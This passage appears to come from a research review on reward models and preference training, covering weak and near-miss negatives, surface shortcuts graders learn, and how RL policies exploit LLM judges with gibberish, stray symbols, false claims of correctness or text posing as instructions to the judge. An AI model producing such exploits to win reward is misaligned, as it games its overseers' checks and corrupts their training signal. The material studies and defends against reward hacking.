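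Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That may be true, but incorrect solutions are unlikely to be better reasoned than correct ones on average. Some of the gain may instead come from features that all four datasets share, or from chance, since the four results are within 1.1 points of each other. By contrast, Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs lowered their policy's scores.

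### Learning a direction

In the simplest demonstration of delta learning, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response and trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which used 5.9 headings on average.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
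| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |

No response in the three-over-two pairs had as many headings as the policy already used, so the policy cannot have reached 81.1 headings by imitation. It learned that more headings are better and kept adding them until nearly every word had its own. This proves that the effect exists, but it is also a warning, because nothing in the pairs showed the policy when to stop.

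Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem about delta learning in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Here a model is a direction in d-dimensional space, and it answers yes or no to a question depending on which side of a dividing plane the question falls. One direction always gives the right answer, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to this true direction. At 36 degrees the model is right 80% of the time, and at 90 degrees its accuracy is no better than chance.

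Two teachers label each question, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label over the weaker teacher's. On average, this moves the student towards the stronger teacher's direction and away from the weaker teacher's. Because the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, the difference between the two directions points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors.

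Write α for the cosine of a model's angle to the true direction, with subscripts for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. Training helps if

(α_chosen − α_rejected) · (1 − α_student²) > α_student · s

The left side is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. The term s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. It is large when the stronger teacher shares the student's mistakes and the weaker one does not. In a space with many dimensions, two random error directions are almost at right angles, so s is usually close to zero. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

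The improvement in this example is tiny, however. If s is zero, the formulas give a best possible accuracy of 80.2%, up from 80%. If training continues past the point of best accuracy, the student keeps turning towards the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher. The theorem shows that weak teachers can help and that training has to stop in time, but it does not explain a gain of six points on language benchmarks.

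The assumption that errors are random is also doubtful for language models, because they learn from much the same text. In the example, the left side of the condition is about 0.096. If the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, training initially makes the student worse when the cosine between the stronger teacher's error direction and the student's is more than about 0.25. Errors that both teachers share with the student do less damage because they largely cancel out.

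### Wrong options in medical questions

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, report a case where training with easily obtained negatives often did worse than training with none. They used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each, but trained the policies to write the answer out. For DPO, the chosen response was the right option and the rejected one was a random wrong option. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy only imitates right answers. The table shows the share of 500 test questions on which the policy reproduced the right answer exactly.

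| Policy | Before training | Imitating right answers | DPO with random wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

On this measure, DPO improved all three policies. It did worse than imitation for two of them and better for the one that started lowest. On word overlap with the right answer, DPO scored below imitation for all three, and for Qwen it scored below the untrained policy (0.099 against 0.126).

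Tanna and Jindal blame the negatives, which they consider arbitrary wrong answers that teach a well-informed policy little. Around step 400, the training loss of the two policies that did badly dropped to 0.066 and 0.030. Pairs with these losses have gradient weights of about 0.06 and 0.03, so the policies had stopped learning much from the pairs. But Tanna and Jindal did not test any harder negatives, and they ran DPO only once per policy.

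It is also unclear whether these negatives were weak. Examiners write wrong options to tempt people who half know the answer. Hamdan and Yuret's near misses were wrong options from the same question. The two studies used much the same kind of negative under different names, so the medical result is poor evidence for or against weak negatives.

### A reward model trained on other people's sentences

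The work covered so far in this section concerns policies. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a grader, using web pages about mathematics and no human labels. The text was cut into 1,536-token passages, with the first 512 tokens of each used as the prompt and the rest as the response. In a batch of 32 passages, each prompt's true continuation is the chosen response and the other 31 continuations are rejected. These rejected continuations, called in-batch negatives, need no extra text, and each batch yields 992 preference pairs. The 11 million training tokens make about 7,200 passages and 222,000 pairs.

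The log ratio of the two sources shows what such a grader should learn. The chosen response comes from the texts that follow prompt x, and the rejected one comes more or less at random from all continuations. Ignoring a small penalty that Fan and colleagues add to the loss, the ideal score is

r(x, y) = log [p(y|x) / p(y)] + c(x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that y follows this prompt, and p(y) is the probability that y follows any prompt. The score measures how well a response fits the prompt, and correctness raises the score only if correct answers follow the prompt more often than wrong ones do.

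Suppose that on the web the train question is followed by the right answer, 15:45, in 60% of cases and by a wrong answer, 15:35, in 10%, and that each makes up 0.1% of continuations across all prompts. With the constant set to zero, the right answer scores 6.4, the wrong one scores 4.6, and a remark that is equally common after any prompt scores 0. The grader ranks all three correctly, but only because most web pages give the right answer. For a question that people usually get wrong, it would score the common mistake above the right answer.

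Training raised the RewardBench 2 average of a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B by up to 7.7 points, and its mathematics score by up to 16.1. Its safety score also rose by up to 5.4 points, although the training text was about mathematics. These are peak gains during training, and scores can vary considerably with the random starting point. The Llama model reached 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while a version built on Qwen2.5 7B reached 57.0.

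In best-of-n selection, the graders helped most with larger policies, but in most settings they did worse than two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen-based grader as the reward for training two Llama policies with GRPO. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Reward used in GRPO | Llama 3B, MATH | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
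|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 7B before reward training | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B after training on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained grader was competitive with the other three, and it was the best of the four for the larger policy on GSM8K. But a reward model with a random, untrained scoring layer (second row) produced much of the improvement. For the smaller policy on MATH, it accounted for 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained. Training on in-batch negatives added another 0.7 to 2.1 points.

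Fan and colleagues call their negatives near misses because passages in a batch often share a topic, vocabulary and style. But a passage from another page is a weak negative, because it doesn't answer the prompt at all. Passages from the same page are harder to reject, and one experiment suggests that they matter. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only between sentences, the passages in a batch came mostly from different pages, and the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.8 points. When they allowed cuts mid-sentence, more passages came from the same page, and the gain was 7.7 points.

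They attribute the difference to harder negatives, but the experiment changed more than the difficulty of the negatives. Cutting only between sentences also meant discarding many passages, and cutting in the middle of a sentence adds a clue, since the true continuation is the one that finishes the sentence.

### Why a grader needs more than a direction

A policy starts with most of its ability, so weak pairs only have to shift it slightly in a useful direction, and the rest of its behavior stays roughly as it was. A new reward model starts with a random scoring layer, so it has to learn the whole order from bad responses to excellent ones from the pairs.

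In the logistic-regression example, a student that is already right 80% of the time can gain a little from the two teachers. But if a grader were trained from scratch on only the same pairs, its weights would point along the difference between the teachers' weights, and it would pick the right label 57% of the time. Real reward models do better than this grader because they start from a language model's representations.

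The pairs also leave out the responses that matter most once the policy has improved. Suppose a 3B model answers the train question with plausible working that ends at 15:35, and a 1.5B model answers "some time in the evening". Training an 8B policy to prefer the first answer could teach it to show its working, and if it can add times, it will then reach the correct answer, 15:45. A reward model trained on the same pair learns to score working above vagueness, but not to score 15:45 above 15:35, which it needs to do once the policy always shows its working.

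The results on reversed pairs support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues' policy improved even when it learned to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. For a grader, every label in those pairs would be wrong, so the better it learned to tell the two kinds of solution apart, the more often it would choose the incorrect one.

The way a developer uses a grader can also make its mistakes more harmful. In best-of-n selection, a single overrated response can spoil the choice, so a grader that ranks ordinary pairs correctly may still select badly. Fan and colleagues saw this when they removed from their loss the penalty that keeps scores close to zero. Without it, the reward model's peak gains were slightly higher on the mathematics, safety and remaining subsets of RewardBench 2. But when it chose among solutions to GSM8K problems, its accuracy peaked with a few candidates, then fell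 below that of a random choice as more were added. With the penalty, accuracy rose with the number of candidates and then levelled off.

Weak negatives may still be useful for training graders. Pace and colleagues' reward models did not get worse as the number of samples grew, unlike several of Xiao and colleagues' policies, and Pukdee and colleagues' graders did well with best-versus-worst pairs when there were few pairs. Weak negatives may well be a good way to teach a grader the rough order of responses before training it on harder negatives.

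None of the studies discussed so far tests this by training the same grader on equal numbers of weak and near-miss negatives for the same chosen responses. *Self-Taught Evaluators* comes close, but the two sets of negatives it compares differ in kind as well as difficulty. Qi and colleagues selected small-margin pairs, which changed the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones.

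## Which surface cues can a grader learn from its negatives?

If rejected responses differ from chosen ones in length, format, tone or author, a grader can rank most pairs correctly without judging the content of either response. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, if most right answers to the train question give the time in bold and most wrong ones don't, a grader could learn to reward bold type, which is easier than learning to add times.

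Such a cue also makes it harder for the grader to learn anything else. Once the grader can separate a pair by a wide margin using bold type alone, training on that pair does little to teach it to check the sum. Held-out pairs from the same source won't expose the problem, because they contain the same cue.

### Sudoku grids that end in 7

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem using Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A small policy received the first part of a grid and wrote the remaining digits. A learned grader estimated the probability that the completed grid was valid.

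Pang and colleagues trained a grader on 500,000 grids labeled valid and 500,000 labeled invalid. The "valid" set included 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the data, that ended in 7. No other grid in the dataset ended in 7. The grader was right on 99.3% of ordinary test grids, but in a separate check it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. When they used its scores as the reward, the policy soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, compared with 74.7% for a policy that only imitated the examples.

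The log ratio explains why so few examples were enough, since the ending 7 appeared among the positives but never among the negatives. If a ninth of the negatives had ended in 7, as expected by chance, those negatives would have outnumbered the 500 mislabelled grids by more than 100 to one.

In another version the labels were all correct, but the negatives were too easy. About 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit in their last nine cells, so the grader could do well just by checking those cells for repeats. Early in training, the policy wrote about 133,000 grids without such a repeat. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, and the grader gave the invalid ones an average score of 0.98 out of 1.

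The same thing happened when the grader learned from real Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, and the policy learned to put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a policy trained by imitation.

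### Judging descriptions by their author

EmoPrefer is a dataset of videos, each with two descriptions of the emotions in it, and people chose the description they thought more accurate. A grader should therefore need to compare both descriptions with the video. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does.

Several judges with 7 billion parameters were trained, some on text alone and some with video frames and sound, and compared with probes. The probes are small logistic-regression models that received only the lengths of the two descriptions, the names of the models that wrote them, or both. The table gives weighted F1 scores, on which random guessing gets about 50.

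| Judge or probe | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs that break the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Probe, author only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Probe, length and author | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, 16 frames and sound | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |
| Trained judge that reasons first, 8 frames | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
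| Judge without preference training | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

A probe given only the name of the model that wrote each description came within two points of the best judge. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the names, the probe fell to 47.3. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and their win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Every pair compared two different models, and in 66% of pairs people preferred the model with the higher win rate in the training data. The judges never received the names, but they could have inferred them from the text, since a simple word-count classifier identified the model 99.5% of the time.

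The last column covers the other 34% of pairs, where people preferred the author who usually loses. The trained judges still chose the usual winner in 59% to 80% of these pairs. The text-only judge did so in 80% of them and, based on the overall scores, seems to have done so in about 90% of the pairs where people preferred the usual winner. A judge that used only the author would have the same rate in both groups, so anything else this judge had learned made a difference of only about ten points.

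Wrong labels, rather than a shortcut, could explain a below-chance score on these pairs. Only one person labeled each pair, and wrong labels are concentrated in this group. If the usual winner were really better in 90% of pairs and 30% of labels were wrong at random, people would appear to prefer the usual winner in 66% of pairs, as they did here. A perfect judge would then agree with 70% of all the labels but only 21% of those in the last column, which is close to the text-only judge's result.

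The comparison between judges is better evidence. The text-only judge could not check a description against the video, yet it did as well as the judges that could. On the pairs of similar length, it was right on 38 that a judge with 12 frames and sound got wrong, and wrong on 37 that the other judge got right.

The judges did not learn their whole preference for the usual winner from these pairs. A judge with no training on EmoPrefer scored 64.3 and chose the usual winner in 64% of the pairs that break the pattern. That judge may share people's taste in style, or the usual winners may write better descriptions.

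Judges that compare two responses can also learn from the order in which the responses appear. On an earlier version of EmoPrefer, a judge trained with the descriptions in only one order scored 79.7 when tested in one order and 30.9 in the other. Yang and colleagues avoided this in the main experiment by training on every pair in both orders.

### Refusals and bullet points in RewardBench 2

Surface cues can also raise a grader's score on a benchmark. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked GPT-4o to propose surface patterns in a dataset without showing it the labels. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a short piece of code that could check every response for it. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

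They applied this method to the six subsets of RewardBench 2. The table shows some of the cues they found. The last column is calculated from their odds ratios.

| Subset | Cue | Associated label | Share with that label when the cue is present | Share when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic word such as "sorry" | Chosen | 89% | 24% |
| Safety | Contains a number | Rejected | 82% | 66% |
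| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 47% | 24% |

The strongest cue in the safety subset was a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information. Every such response in the set-aside data was a chosen one. The labels may well be right, since refusing is often the correct reply. But a grader that rewards apologies and refusals would do well on these pairs without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and it would also reward needless refusals.

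Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these cues, so their results show what a grader could exploit, not whether existing graders do. A pattern qualified with as few as five occurrences, so some of the percentages may come from very few responses. None of the 95 candidate patterns qualified in the subset on following precise instructions.

### How to test for shortcuts

A developer can run four tests:

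- Train a small classifier on style features alone, such as length, punctuation and common function words. If it beats chance on held-out pairs, the pairs contain a shortcut.
- Score the grader separately on pairs of nearly equal length. A large drop suggests that it relies on length.
- Have one model paraphrase both responses in every pair, then score the grader again. A large drop suggests that it relies on wording.
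- Leave out all the negatives from one source during training, then test the grader on them. A large drop suggests that it learned the habits of the other sources.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used the style classifier and the paraphrase test to check their benchmark of 2,830 pairs, which tests whether a grader can tell which answer suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair. Its prompt for the chosen answer listed what the user wanted, and its prompt for the rejected answer included an instruction to avoid those points. Using the same model for both answers removes the cue that spoiled EmoPrefer, but the two prompts could still produce different styles.

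Ma and colleagues trained one style classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words and another on five measures, including length and punctuation. The classifiers were right on 61% to 65% of held-out answers across three subject areas. Ma and colleagues conclude that style does not reliably separate the two sides of a pair. However, the six reward models in their paraphrase test averaged only 60% to 68% on the original answers, so style alone did about as well as some of them. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on this benchmark, and the reward models may have used other cues. But a grader trained on pairs made this way could score well above chance without learning what any user wanted.

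General quality could also help a grader tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. People rated the chosen answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the subject area, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55.

For the paraphrase test, Qwen2.5 32B reworded every answer while keeping its meaning. The accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that they don't depend on exact wording. But their accuracies on the original answers differ by up to 6.5 points from the same models' averages in the main results, and it is unclear why. A paraphrase can also preserve an answer's length and structure, and Ma and colleagues do not report how well the style classifiers did on the reworded answers.

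Length matching has a similar weakness because it removes only one cue. On the EmoPrefer pairs of similar length, the length-only probe dropped to 40.0, but the author-only probe still scored 63.6.

The held-out source is the most demanding of the four tests, because it covers cues that the developer hasn't thought of. None of the studies in this section ran it on a modern reward model. The closest result comes from a third Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which all the training grids ended in 1, although the last digit was irrelevant to the task. The grader accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in another digit.

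A style classifier can detect a cue in the data but cannot show that a grader uses it. To test whether a model uses a cue, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove the cue from a text without changing the correct label, then measured how much the model's prediction changed. They tested ten cues in MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, while the related RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six.

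### Weakening a cue

The most direct remedy is to add or select negatives that contain the cue. Park and colleagues did this in OffsetBias by pairing polished wrong answers with plainer right ones.

Ravuru and Srivastava used a similar method on a classifier of toxic comments, where the negative examples are harmless comments. The classifier had learned to treat words for religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations as signs of toxicity. They selected equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without each cue, and retrained only the classifier's last layer on them. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups of people. The lowest of these accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

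A developer can also keep the same pairs and give less weight to those that depend on a cue. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used fixed rules to make edited versions of each chosen response, for instance by removing headings, bullet points, filler or confident phrases. During training, they measured how much the edits changed the margin. If m is the original margin and m′ the margin after an edit, the pair's weight is

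sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ · (share of edits with m′ < 0)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The constant μ sets an extra penalty for edits that reverse the grader's preference. Suppose the chosen answer to the train question gives the time in bold, and removing the bold reduces its margin over the 15:35 answer from 1.2 to 0.5. The sensitivity is 0.7, so the pair keeps 30% of its normal weight.

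Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on three benchmarks, but did not use the models to train a policy. In the Hard category of RM-Bench, surface cues predict quality poorly.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 41.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
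| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 50.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary training | 49.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 54.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest where we would expect, but even the better model gets little more than half of the Hard pairs right. The larger model hardly improved on RewardBench 2, and Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs.

With weights calculated once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5 on the Hard pairs, worse than with no weighting. A reward model at that point has not yet learned which cues to rely on, so its sensitivity does little to predict which cues it will use later.

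Because the formula uses the absolute change in the margin, it gives the minimum weight to a pair whose margin falls from 8 to 7, even though the grader's preference is as clear as before. DynaCF also edits only the chosen responses, so it can miss a cue that appears mainly in the rejected ones.

Another option is to train on the edited responses as extra preference pairs, often called counterfactual pairs. Adding them to DynaCF lowered the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score from 73.1 to 72.6, or to 71.8 with more weight on them. Both scores are above the 69.0 from ordinary training, but Liu and colleagues report no results for the extra pairs without DynaCF. One possible reason for the drop is that some edits remove useful information, which they acknowledge can happen, and the extra pairs then teach the grader that losing this information doesn't matter.

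### When the cue goes with quality

Removing a cue can also remove real quality that is correlated with it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a stronger model answers the train question correctly 80% of the time and a weaker one 60%. If each model writes half the answers, the scores from a perfect grader of correctness will have a correlation of 0.22 with which model wrote the answer. Any method that forces this correlation towards zero must make the perfect grader worse.

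Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to remove the cues from their judges. They adapted ODIN, a method that gives a reward model separate scores for content and length, and added a third score for the author. Training penalized any correlation between the content score and either length or the author's win rate, and they used only the content score in the test. The text-only model scored 50.5 on EmoPrefer with the penalty and 61.3 without it. The model may have learned almost nothing about content, but Yang and colleagues note that the penalty may also have removed what it had learned.

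Ravuru and Srivastava's statistical test for suspicious cues flagged words such as "excellent" and "terrible" in film reviews, although a classifier of positive and negative reviews should use exactly these words. Erasing these cues from the classifier's representations reduced its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%.

One debiasing method discouraged a toxic-comment classifier from relying on the cues that Ravuru and Srivastava had found, most of which referred to groups of people. In their comparison with a version that targeted only insults, this classifier was better on harmless comments about all eight groups but worse on toxic comments about all eight. The loss in accuracy on toxic comments therefore affected the same people the method was supposed to help.

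Balancing the data avoids some of this damage because the grader can still reward quality wherever it occurs. Yang and colleagues recommend that each author win half of its pairs against every other author, so that accuracy still predicts the label but the author's identity doesn't.

But balancing by discarding pairs can raise the share of wrong labels. In EmoPrefer, it would keep all 552 pairs in which the usual winner lost and roughly 552 of the 1,073 in which it won. If 30% of the labels are wrong, as in the example above, most of the errors are in the pairs the usual winner lost, and balancing would increase that share to 42%. A developer who balances this way therefore needs more than one person to check the surprising pairs, and Yang and colleagues recommend several annotators for each pair.

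## How does a policy in training find what the grader never learned to reject?

Suppose a grader passes only 1% of wrong answers, and a developer uses it to choose among 64 answers to a problem the policy cannot solve. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. With 256 answers, the chance rises to about 92%.

The assumption of independence matters. If the grader passed every wrong answer to one prompt in a hundred and none to the other prompts, 64 samples would do no more harm than one. If it always passed answers with one particular fault, and 1% of answers had it, the figure would again be 47%, and every wrong answer it passed would have that fault.

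In reinforcement learning, a rare fault that the grader accepts can spread until it appears in nearly every response. Which fault spreads first depends on the policy as well as the grader, because training cannot reward a response that the policy never generates.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two factors in a single number, which they call exposure:

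exposure = N · p · a

A fault's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of responses in a training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the fault, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. This is the expected number of responses with the fault that are rewarded per step at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, a fault that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A fault that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.2% of responses has an exposure of 0.46. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the fault with the highest exposure.

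Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on mathematics problems. An LLM judge compared each final answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of content-free response, including stray symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims to be correct and text posing as an instruction to the judge. Before training, they used 471 problems to measure how often each of seven judges accepted each kind. They also measured how often the starting policy produced each kind.

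The policy almost never wrote content-free responses on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 samples fell into any of the 14 kinds, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the rates artificially by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by content-free responses. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a kind rare in one was common in another.

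In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited a fault. The fault it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In 5, it ranked highest on neither factor.

Faults with higher exposure also took off sooner. The policy had earned between 234 and 804 rewards for a fault before it took off, so a fault that earned rewards twice as fast took off in about half the time. The line Lyu and colleagues fitted gives about 138 steps to takeoff at an exposure of 2 and 67 at an exposure of 4. At the natural exposure of 0.03, which is far outside the range of the data, the line would give more than 10,000 steps, compared with the 300 in these runs.

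The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they came from only three starting policies. Six further runs provide better evidence. Each had a different starting policy and only two kinds of fault, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In every run, the policy produced one fault more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The fault with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

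These experiments used a small policy and 14 known kinds of fault, so they cannot show what a larger policy might find on its own. Large judges can also have this weakness. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge released in 2026 accepted one content-free response on 85% of the problems, though it rejected nearly all the other content-free responses.

Blocking a known fault delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the fault that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited another fault instead, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, another fault later became much more frequent, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

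### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Exploitation appeared in 12 runs, all on hard prompts, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did not appear on easy prompts, solved five to seven times in eight, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO compares the responses in a group. The advantage is how far a response's reward lies above the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, and it sets how strongly training reinforces the response. In a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response has an advantage of

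√[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

If a content-free response is the only one of eight to pass, its advantage is 2.47. If six correct responses also pass, its advantage is only 0.35. On average, accepted exploits had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones. The judges accepted content-free responses at the same rate on both (14.7%), so they were no easier to fool on hard prompts. However, the hard and easy prompts came from different mixtures of sources, which could account for part of the difference in advantage.

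It follows that a fault spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average response. One run showed this clearly. The fault with the highest exposure passed 30% of the time, while the starting policy's outputs passed 26% of the time, and it never took off. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that takes the difference into account:

p · (a − q₀) / √[q₀(1 − q₀)]

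where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, this score separated the exploited faults from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone. A test of the judge therefore gives a good idea of which faults are dangerous. To tell which of them will spread first, a developer has to sample the policy too.

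### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a final answer matches the reference answer. They tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted as correct. After fine-tuning, 73% of the answers the model passed were correct, up from 68%, and it passed 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%.

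They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. The rule-based checker graded each answer, and the grading model rechecked the answers that the checker rejected. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks at each policy's best point in training.

| Source of the reward | Policy's score | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0 | No |
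| Checker and the original model | 57.3 | No |
| Checker and the fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | Yes |

After about 450 training iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply. Most of the exploits were isolated symbols or long stretches of meaningless text.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their smaller policy, training against each judge from the same three starting policies. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. Yet the fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. Two of the content-free responses passed the fine-tuned verifier on 63% and 61% of problems, but passed the original model on only 13% and 37%.

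An accuracy test on ordinary answers is unlikely to detect this weakness. The policy naturally wrote content-free responses so rarely that a random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including any. A verifier that accepted every such response would score almost as well on the test as one that rejected them.

A gap in the verifier's negatives may have caused the weakness, but Huang and colleagues did not vary the negatives, so their experiment cannot confirm it. They trained the verifier on labelled data by rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's own outputs when they reach the right result. If those data came from ordinary attempts at problems, content-free answers would have been as rare in training as in the accuracy test.

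The original model and the fine-tuned verifier also had different prompts. The verifier's prompt included the original question as well as the two answers. In the prompts that Lyu and colleagues copied from Huang and colleagues, only the original model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, which may explain some of that model's resistance.

Fine-tuning does not always make a verifier easier to exploit. xVerify, a family of verifiers from another group, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues tried 13 types of content-free answer on the verifiers. None of the six types they present as representative passed xVerify more than 1.1% of the time, and a policy trained against its 3-billion-parameter version did not exploit it. They suggest that an answer has more opportunity to sway a verifier that reasons in text. That may be right, but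 xVerify also had its own training data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of omitting the reasoning from the effect of the negative examples.

Fine-tuning lowered the rate at which Huang and colleagues' own verifier accepted gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, but made it worse at rejecting the other five of these six types. The policy still learned to write gibberish, so roughly halving the acceptance rate was not enough to protect the verifier.

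### Fluent wrong solutions

The judges discussed so far had a reference answer. For the train question, such a judge can reject 15:35 because it differs from 15:45, without doing any arithmetic. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) removed the reference answer. The judge received a GSM8K problem and a proposed solution, and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. The policy's reward was the judge's confidence in a "yes".

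Wang trained two Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight general-purpose models that had no special training as judges. There were 12 combinations, or cells, with two to four runs each. The table shows six cells and a control that rewarded correct final answers. The percentages were measured on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
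|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| None (correctness as reward) | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| None (correctness as reward) | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

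Wang recorded acceptance in 11 of the 12 cells, and it rose in all of them. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12. On a larger test of 500 problems, rewarding correctness improved the 1.5B policy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so this policy missed a real improvement when it was trained against the judges. Rewarding correctness improved the 0.5B policy by 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may be due to the training method. The method does not explain why the 0.5B policy's accuracy collapsed under the weaker judges, because it did not collapse in the control, where correctness was rewarded.

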